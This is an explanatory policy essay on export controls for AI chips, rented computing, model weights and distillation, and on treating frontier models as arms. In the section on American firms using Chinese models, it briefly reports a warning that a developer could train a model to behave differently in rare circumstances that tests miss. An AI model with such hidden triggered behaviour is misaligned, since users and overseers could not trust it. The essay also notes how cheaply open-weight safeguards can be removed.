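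The density test stops sellers from avoiding the controls by splitting a chip into several smaller ones. Suppose a firm replaces a chip that scores 8,000 with four chips, each scoring 2,000 and measuring 250 square millimetres. Each is below the 4,800 threshold but has a density of 2,000 ÷ 250 = 8, so it still needs a licence.

Sellers of chips in a band just below these limits had to notify BIS and could ship if it did not object within 25 days. The revised rules applied to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), because buyers had been sending chips to China through third countries. Companies with headquarters in China needed a licence wherever they took delivery.

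Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the new thresholds. It scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the notification band began for chips with its density of about 2.9. The formula measures calculation but not memory, and the H20 had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The chip could therefore still be valuable to Chinese companies despite its low score.

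### Dutch and Japanese controls

American controls on chipmaking machines would have achieved little if customers could have bought the machines from ASML or Tokyo Electron instead, the risk Ding and Dafoe had pointed out. The obvious remedy was for the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate.

The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its EUV lithography machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. Early in 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to tighten controls further. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that summer, and in September the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's older but still advanced lithography machines. Mondaq interprets the American changes to equipment controls in October 2023 as an attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

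The three governments had different reasons to agree. China was ASML's largest market in 2024, because Chinese factories could still buy its less advanced machines in large numbers. Each tightening of the rules therefore cost a Dutch company money for a policy the US government had designed. Any control on AI that depends on allies will also cost their companies money for another country's policy, unless the allies share the fear behind it.

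### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

In the 1990s Washington used a similar score, based on how many millions of theoretical operations a machine could perform each second, to control computer exports. From 1996 a civilian buyer in China, Russia or India could get a computer rated up to 7,000 without a licence. The government raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years.

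The US government had to keep raising its performance limit for computer exports because ordinary machines kept catching up with it. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, which the government had supposedly classed as a weapon. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the controls had become ineffective, partly because buyers could link cheap machines together to match an expensive one.

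The same pattern has started with AI chips. The 2023 rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026), Chinese firms bought more than a million graphics cards just under the limits this year to use for AI.

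The present chip controls are easier to defend than the old limits because they aim to keep China behind the United States. The old limits were meant to stop rivals from reaching a certain level of computing, such as enough to simulate nuclear explosions, and they became pointless once anyone could buy that much in a shop. A chip that scores 4,800 helps less than Nvidia's newer B300, which scores about 54,000, so the present controls can widen China's gap with the United States even though China has plenty of weaker chips. But as the best chips improve, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary products, and pressure to raise it grows.

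### Sales to China in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules. A few months later it allowed them again. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on its chips than if China had none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The word offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and within weeks China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

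The administration went further in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a rule that ended the presumption of refusal for chips such as the H200, which has the same score as the H100. BIS would consider each application on its merits if the seller certified that American customers had enough supply, had the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and checked who would use them, including remote users. The policy covered chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the old threshold. In effect, Washington had raised the limit as it did in the 1990s, although exporters still needed a licence. Beijing again told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

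Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic can justify either refusing or allowing sales to a rival, because a supplier has leverage only while the rival depends on it. Refusing sales uses that leverage but erodes the dependence behind it, while allowing them preserves the dependence but strengthens the rival in the meantime. Anyone who wants to treat AI like semiconductors therefore still has to choose between restricting and allowing access.

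### Renting chips abroad

The controls also left a gap for customers who used chips remotely. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent time on one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that as the rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of advanced AI chips, with imports far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

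80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. Rented computing power has supported leading Chinese models too. In an interview with the Hindustan Times, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recalled a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

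The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance before it wrote a new rule. On 31 May 2026 it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world those companies operated (BIS, 2026). The guidance covered a Chinese firm's own chips in Malaysia, but it did not plainly cover a Malaysian firm that rented chips to Chinese customers.

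The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addressed chip rental in November. It requires a licence to sell advanced chips to overseas data centres if the seller knows they serve customers from China or another country under an American arms embargo. Arms policy therefore determines which customers are restricted, although the chips are commercial goods. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also requires a licence for nearly all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

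The requirement for data centres applies above 12 million points of total processing performance, added up over all the chips that serve these customers. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, their combined score was about 38 million, three times the threshold. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips by December 2025. At 36,000 points each, that is 300 times the threshold. The rule therefore affects projects far smaller than those of the leading American developers.

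Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule covers data centres that change their customers later, whoever holds the chips by then. The threshold counts linked data centres together, even if the links are only digital.

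Some ways around the rule remain. The National Law Review points out that it does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported, so a Chinese company may still rent computing power in Texas. The company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It would be hard to train one large model on these chips, because training requires them to communicate constantly, but the company could still run many copies of a finished model.

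The legal basis is uncertain. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this rental business, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers from Congress. Fedasiuk said the department's lawyers had decided in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority over such services. A data centre that loses its licence case has good grounds to sue.

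### Chinese computing power and chip output

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. IAPS puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China at 15%, a ratio of five to one, while 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to one. The estimates may differ partly because of timing, since Phillips-Robins and his co-authors expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. Neither ratio is precise, because nobody outside China has a full count of its chips. The ratios also don't measure the effect of the controls, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones even without them.

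The effect is clearer in chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, though much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories must make processors with older equipment. They also can't make enough fast memory, which American rules have barred foreign suppliers from selling to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of the AI chips it made this year. For the rest it relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

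The controls have been much worse at keeping China from using American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, through legal purchases, smuggling and, above all, rental. One smuggling network, which moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Phenomenal World puts China's black market in AI chips at $1 billion. Legal and illegal trade can be hard to tell apart in the statistics. Fedasiuk pointed out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. But that figure is based on where Nvidia sent its invoices, and most of those chips went elsewhere, not necessarily to China.

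Enforcement has sometimes made a large difference. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for exporting AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, though some of those chips may have stayed in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent.

On this evidence, the controls work best where the chokepoint is narrowest. The Dutch government has to supervise only one maker of EUV machines, which are each the size of a bus, while customs officers have to watch for millions of chips small enough to carry in a suitcase.

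### Whether the controls sped up Chinese substitutes

Critics argue that the controls taught China to do without American chips. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who wrote that "Scarcity fosters innovation." He expected China to learn to train models efficiently and later to make its own advanced chips. Phenomenal World argues that the controls were not stopping China, citing DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused Nvidia to lose almost $600 billion in market value in January 2025. Either the ban had failed and DeepSeek had American chips, or it had worked and DeepSeek had shown that good models do not need them.

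DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model behind R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS changed the test in October 2023. The likeliest explanation for DeepSeek's success, which the dilemma leaves out, is therefore a badly drawn threshold, and the case is weaker evidence about controls in general.

IAPS replies to Villasenor that if scarcity were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and countries would be taxing chip imports, but both are buying as many as they can. This is a good argument about AI developers, who would always rather have more chips, but it does not settle the question for chipmakers. Huawei can gain from a ban that hurts DeepSeek, because every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia is a potential customer. Those sales would help pay for better products, as in the cumulative logic that Ding and Dafoe describe.

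It is hard to establish how much of Huawei's growth is due to the controls. Beijing set targets for chip self-sufficiency in 2015, years before the 2022 rule, and has twice discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it would probably have supported domestic suppliers anyway. But the controls made that policy easier to enforce because they made American supply unreliable, which gave Chinese buyers their own reason to look for alternatives.

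So far the slowing effect has been larger. Four years after the first rule, Chinese output is about one-fiftieth of American output, and its reliance on foreign memory and machines still limits it. This could change if Chinese engineers build a working substitute for ASML's machines, and the controls give them a strong reason to try. The critics are forecasting the 2030s, so evidence from 2026 cannot refute them. Their forecast also matters less to people who think the next few years of AI development will be decisive, because they would value a delay even if China eventually caught up.

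A country under pressure can also retaliate. IAPS compares compute to oil and cites the American oil embargo of 1941, which limited Japan's supplies. But the embargo also helped bring about Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and its invasion of the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. China's response has been economic, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. American manufacturers need these metals for electronics and weapons, and China is the dominant supplier.

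### Subsidies and public stakes

Export controls limit what China can get from the chokepoints. The United States also aims to bring more of the chokepoints into the country, because an earthquake in Taiwan or a Chinese blockade of the island could cut off most of the world's advanced processors. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in factory subsidies and a tax credit worth 25% of the investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The largest awards included up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC and $6.1 billion for Micron.

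The Trump administration disliked giving the money away. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of promised but unpaid support for Intel into just under 10% of the company's shares. Intel is the only American firm that both designs and manufactures advanced processors, and it had been losing ground to TSMC for years. The government took no board seat, but it got the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from leaving manufacturing. The Defense Department also took a large stake in the owner of Mountain Pass, a rare-earth mine in California, and agreed to buy its output for ten years.

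Others have proposed public stakes in AI companies, mostly to share the profits rather than to secure supply. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested taxing large American companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. A company that paid for ten years would transfer roughly a fifth of its equity. In 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to severe economic disruption.

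Shares without special rights, like the government's in Intel, bring in money but give little say over customers. A stake meant to control access would need a veto over sales, which export licensing already provides without any purchase. As a shareholder, however, the government would profit when an AI company sold more abroad and lose money whenever its licensing officers refused a buyer. The 25% charge on Nvidia's H200 sales to China has already created a similar conflict of interest.

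Subsidies for data centres are harder to justify than subsidies for chip factories. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modelled a typical American data centre that draws 100 megawatts and is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Losing the usual state tax breaks would cost it $338 million, while a one-year delay in starting up would cost $543 million. Most of the budget goes on chips and other equipment, which cost much the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds. The researchers advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money on an already lucrative industry.

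## Can AI models be controlled in the way chips are?

Chip controls have worked best on the bulkiest product in the supply chain, a machine that only one company makes. The American and Chinese governments have since also tried to license AI models, using training-compute thresholds that resemble the chip rules' limits on speed. But a model can reach foreigners as weights, hosted access or outputs (the text and code it produces). The table shows which of the properties that help officials control chips each form has.

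| Property of chips | Weights | Hosted access | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | No: a file that anyone can send over the internet | Partly: the customer is remote, but the model runs on chips in a known building | No: text on a screen |
| Countable | Barely: officials can measure a model's size but not how many copies exist | Yes: the provider can record every account and request | Only until the customer passes them on |
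| Few makers | Yes at the frontier, though others catch up within months | Yes, for the same models | No: every customer can generate them |
| Hard to copy | Only while the developer keeps the file secret | Yes: the customer never holds the model | No: a customer can save every answer |

Model weights are much easier to smuggle than chips, though they seem the natural counterpart because whoever holds them keeps the model. At one byte per number, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia needed 60 hard drives for their training data, but they could probably have carried the finished model home on one or two. A licence requirement binds the company that owns the weights but does not stop a thief, so any control on weights depends on how well the developer guards them.

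### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out the first American controls on model weights a week before President Biden left office. The framework, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also covered chips and divided the world into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the first tier had 18 countries, and sellers could ship advanced chips there without a licence. BIS would by default refuse licences for the third tier, which included China. Most countries were in the second tier, including India, Switzerland and Mexico (Crouse, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*). BIS would normally approve sales to each of these countries until it reached a fixed allocation of chips, and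 refuse them after that.

Large data-centre companies could get a single authorisation to build in many countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other country. A company with 100,000 chips could therefore put 25,000 outside the allied group, but only by spreading them over at least four countries.

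For models, the rule required a licence to send weights to many countries if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take nearly four months to reach that total. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could still move weights to their own data centres abroad, except in countries under an arms embargo.

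BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had passed the threshold. This second exemption was sensible, because a licence requirement achieves nothing if the buyer can download something better for free. It also meant that the control would cover fewer models with every strong open-weight release, including Chinese ones.

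As chips get faster, a fixed limit on chip speed gradually covers ordinary products, as the 1990s limits did with Apple's desktop computer. A fixed limit on training compute has the opposite problem, because training gets more efficient and the limit gradually misses capable models. If compute needs fall as fast as the training costs that Goldstein and Salib describe, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and its developer would no longer need a licence.

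On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. A year later, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because the department had only promised to repeal it. The department did so in the data-centre rule of November 2026. The control on weights was therefore in effect for 22 months without anyone having to obey it, so we have no evidence of whether it would have worked.

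### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls of their own. Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 23 AI technologies among them, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence. The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but the requirement that exporters register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance took effect at once, including for transfers already under way.

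The prohibited items mostly concern state security. They include large models trained on "core data" (China's most sensitive class of data), AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for use in defence or critical infrastructure, and tools that write malicious code and disguise it from security software. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the items that need a licence range from software for finding security flaws to translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages.

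The most important licence requirement covers the weights, source code and architecture of leading large models. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

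ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compared these tests with existing models. By October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test fits Chinese models well because their developers are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a small part of the network at a time. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, or about 4%, are active for each token. A count of training operations understates such a model's capability. But a developer could choose to stop just short of 2 trillion parameters, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the chip thresholds. The top-ten test is harder to avoid because it moves with the frontier, but it is also harder to apply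 because the draft names no ranking body and existing rankings often disagree.

The ministry also had to decide what counts as exporting a model, which is not a physical object. Its answer depends on how the foreign customer gets the model.

| How a foreign customer gets a covered model | Does it count as an export? |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to a model in China through an app, a website or a programming interface | No |
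| Receives the weights and runs the model | Yes, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property |
| Uses the model on the developer's own servers abroad | Yes, though the developer may get an automatic licence |
| Uses a lightweight version on a phone or computer | No, though the ministry has not fully defined "lightweight" |

The third row is stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which let American companies place weights in their own data centres in most countries without a licence. Selling a company can also count as an export. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk expects that similar deals would need an export licence under the new rules, wherever the company had moved.

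These controls are looser than they look because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Technology that is already public falls outside the catalogue, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source projects would get automatic licences once they register. ChinaTalk points out that developers now have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Registration will still give Beijing advance notice of releases, and withdrawing an automatic licence is easier than restricting releases that never needed one.

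The ministry says it aims to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China leverage, such as rare-earth processing. The draft fits both aims, because foreigners could use a covered model but not have a copy of it, which keeps the technology secret and lets the Chinese provider watch for misuse.

### Distillation

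A competitor can learn a great deal from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and any reasoning, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Examples from the internet contain mistakes and often omit the reasoning. A strong model's answers are more reliable and can set out each step, so the weaker model learns methods as well as results. The developer still needs chips, but it avoids much of the expensive trial and error behind the original model.

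Companies also distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and nobody objects to that. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* explains that the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts, proxy networks that hide where requests come from, and breaches of the providers' terms. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* reported that a White House memo of April 2026 described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on the practice. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who called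 the American claims "utterly groundless".

The best evidence on distillation is in the providers' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and message counts alone do not show what the senders did with the answers. The indirect evidence is that Chinese models are better than China's computing power would predict. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, whereas its best models are about six and a half months behind. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap and helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would. Skilled engineers and published research could also explain some of the difference, so the think tank's figure may be too high, though even half that effect would be large.

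Export licences are badly suited to stopping this leak, because each answer is harmless by itself. A provider can look for suspicious patterns, but a careful customer can avoid creating them. If Alibaba had spread its 151 million messages over 10,000 accounts, each would have sent about 170 a day, a number a busy programmer's tools could easily reach. The provider must therefore check every customer's identity or limit what honest customers can do. Developers' recent restrictions on start-ups and researchers are early examples of such measures.

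### Open-weight models and the shrinking lead

Open-weight release weakens control over a model more than distillation does, and developers do it deliberately. Users can keep the model permanently and remove its safeguards with a little more training, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes.

Estimates of how far these models trail the frontier depend on what people measure.

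| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models against American ones, across dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models against leading closed American ones | Just over 4 months |
| House committees, November 2026 | A Chinese open-weight model against Mythos Preview, in building cyberattacks | About 5 months |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The last row comes from a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The report relies on an American developer, which reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months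 earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far in cybersecurity. The committees' chairmen add that anyone can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

This weakens the case for controlling weights by licence, since the United States cannot license the weights of Chinese models. The US government also does not seem eager to restrict American weights. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, finished in August 2026, apparently leaves out open-weight models.

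### American companies that use Chinese models

The House committees spent seven months investigating how far Chinese models had spread through American business and published their findings on 20 November 2026. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls each day. IANS also reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

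Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not contracted with or paid any Chinese developer. Sales figures therefore miss most of this use. Download counts can overstate it, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file many times. A Chinese official claimed more than 10 billion downloads of the country's open-source models in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

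The chairmen, both Republicans, compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and help American companies build open-weight alternatives.

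The comparison holds for the difficulty of replacement, as DoorDash's six months suggests. It describes dependence less well, because a phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded model keeps working if its developer disappears. Airbnb also runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees concede substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Beijing could withhold the next version, and some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Airbnb could then keep using its ageing model while it looked for another.

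A more serious worry is that a developer could train a model to act differently in rare circumstances, which the committees warn ordinary tests may not detect. The chairmen also admit that models are harder to deal with than radios, because engineers can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin. A ban would be easy to enforce in a federal contract that names its suppliers, but very hard to enforce on a small firm three steps down the supply chain.

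### What a lead of a few months is worth

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which quotes him, notes that he also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, which help Chinese developers catch up.

The best argument for protecting a short lead is security. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few dozen defenders in April, and a comparable open-weight model was available by September. That gave the defenders five months to find and repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. Five months is much more useful to a browser maker that sends out repairs every week than to a manufacturer of hospital scanners whose customers update their machines every two years. The committees cite a warning from South Korea, where attackers broke into several large banks and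 other financial institutions within days of each other in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open-weight models, but not whether these attacks would have failed without one.

Leads in AI do not seem to have grown so far, although some people expect them to because a company with a better model can use it to do better research. Chinese models are still about six months behind, almost two years after DeepSeek's R1, and the Mozilla estimate suggests that the gap to open-weight models has narrowed. Distillation may be hiding an advantage of this kind. If it closes half the gap, ending it would roughly double the American lead to 13 months without any new chip controls.

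People who see little value in a short lead can argue that companies change slowly, and that slow adopters lose little when a model arrives five months late. Refusing foreign customers also sends them to Chinese models they can download for free, and the American company loses income that would have paid for its next model. Some critics suspect the companies' motives as well. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that leading American companies have genuine safety concerns but also "commercial anxiety" about cheaper Chinese rivals.

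The security argument for restricting access is convincing for a few dangerous abilities, because the delay gives particular people time for a known task, such as defenders making repairs. It does not justify restrictions meant to preserve a general advantage in business software, where the lead is too short for most customers to notice. It also fails if defenders have not begun repairs by the time an open-weight equivalent appears, because the restriction has then only kept out paying customers.

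### Why hosted access does not fit export law

A provider can end hosted access to a model in seconds, without help from customs officers or allied governments. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it had to deal with only one company. The US government has no such power over an H100 chip already in Shenzhen or model weights saved on a laptop.

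Export law is designed for things that move, and it usually depends on what crossed the border, where it went and who received it. Suppose an engineer in Jakarta asks a model in Virginia to fix a faulty program. The model sends back corrected code, but its weights and the chips it runs on stay in Virginia, and the engineer learns nothing about how the model works. If anything was exported, it was the corrected code, and a few lines of ordinary code rarely need a licence. BIS long took the same view of the remote use of rented computers.

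Both attempts to license models avoided the difficulty. The Diffusion Rule required licences to move weights and extended that control to some rented computing. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unlicensed export of a model. A data centre that trains a model for a Chinese customer has to hand over the finished weights, which then cross the border. Under China's draft, use through an app or a programming interface is not an export.

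A government that wants to license hosted access has to change what it regulates. It could examine outputs, but the provider would then have to judge many millions of times a day whether an answer contained controlled technology. Or it could regulate the service. GAO notes that the American export-control act of 2018 covers certain high-risk activities of Americans as well as goods, much as the 2022 chip rules restricted American engineers who worked for Chinese factories. The licence would still have to identify the customer, which may be difficult because coding tools such as Cursor pass on requests from programmers in many countries to models that other companies host, and the host may see only the toolmaker's account.

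## Defence goods: arms licensing and the encryption precedent

A licence for hosted access would have to cover a service and name the customer. American arms law already works this way. An American who trains foreign soldiers to use a missile needs the government's approval even if the missile never leaves the country, and an arms licence names the buyer, the product and its purpose. If frontier models have become military technology, arms law may suit them better than the rules for chips.

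### How governments sell arms abroad

A defence good is an item designed or listed for military use, and exporting it requires government approval by default. The US State Department keeps the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories cover rifles, warships and nerve agents, along with the drawings and know-how for making them. A catch-all category lets officials add items that fit nowhere else.

An American company that wants to sell anti-tank missiles to Poland must be registered with the State Department, as every American arms maker must, even if it sells only at home. It then applies for a licence for that sale, and the Polish government signs a certificate promising not to pass the missiles on without American consent. If the sale is large, the administration notifies Congress, which has 15 days to try to block it because Poland is in NATO, rather than the 30 days it has for most countries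 outside the alliance. After delivery, American officials may visit the depot to check that the missiles are still there.

Other exporters demand similar promises and enforce them. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine, although Germany had owned it for years.

Dual-use goods go through the Commerce Department's lighter system. The two regimes differ at almost every step.

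| Step | Defence goods | Dual-use goods |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | The maker registers with the State Department | No registration |
| Starting point | The seller needs approval for nearly every country | The seller needs a licence only if the item, destination, user or use triggers one |
| Foreign colleagues | Officials count every citizenship a person has held | Officials count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence |
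| Parts in foreign products | One listed part usually puts the whole product under American control | American parts usually matter only above 25% of the product's value |
| Services | Training and technical help need approval | Mostly free, with exceptions such as help for Chinese chip factories |
| Large sales | Congress receives notice | No notice for individual sales |

A company can also sell through the US government in a government-to-government sale. The foreign state signs a contract with the US government, which buys the weapons from the manufacturer and passes them on, usually with training and spare parts. The buyer gets the same support as American forces but depends on the US government for maintenance, often for decades.

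Sellers use that dependence as leverage. American law lets foreign governments use American weapons mainly for self-defence and internal security. After Turkey used them to invade Cyprus in 1974, Congress imposed an arms embargo that lasted until 1978. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey made parts for the aircraft and says it had paid $1.4 billion towards jets it never received.

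### Withheld source code

A modern fighter depends on software, and sellers often keep the source code, the readable text that programmers need to change it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes India's purchase of French Rafale jets. Indian analysts complain that India bought a jet "without its brain", because France kept the code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic-warfare equipment. India therefore needs French authorisation for any substantial change, including fitting its own missiles.

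The F-35 caused a similar quarrel among close allies. Britain had promised about $2 billion towards its development, and in 2006 threatened to pull out unless it could operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. It stayed after receiving assurances, but in 2009 an American official said that no partner would get the source code. Israel negotiated the right to install some of its own weapons and electronics. When Europeans worried in March 2025 that Washington could disable their jets remotely, the programme's office denied that a "kill switch" existed. The likelier problem, which the denial did not cover, is that an F-35 soon becomes much less useful without American spare parts and updated data on enemy radars.

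Buyers of hosted AI have even less control over it than India has over its French-built Rafale jets. India could fly its Rafales tomorrow whatever Paris decides, but a ministry that uses an American model over the internet holds neither the source code nor the weights, so it depends on the provider for continued access.

### The argument that frontier models are defence goods

The case for moving frontier models into arms law runs as follows:

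1. Governments license arms by default because arms give a military advantage and states are their main users.
2. Frontier models give a military advantage, especially in cyber operations.
3. The state is one of their main users.
4. Allies differ in how far a government can trust them, so their access should differ too.
5. So foreign customers should need approval by default, with easier terms for the closest allies.

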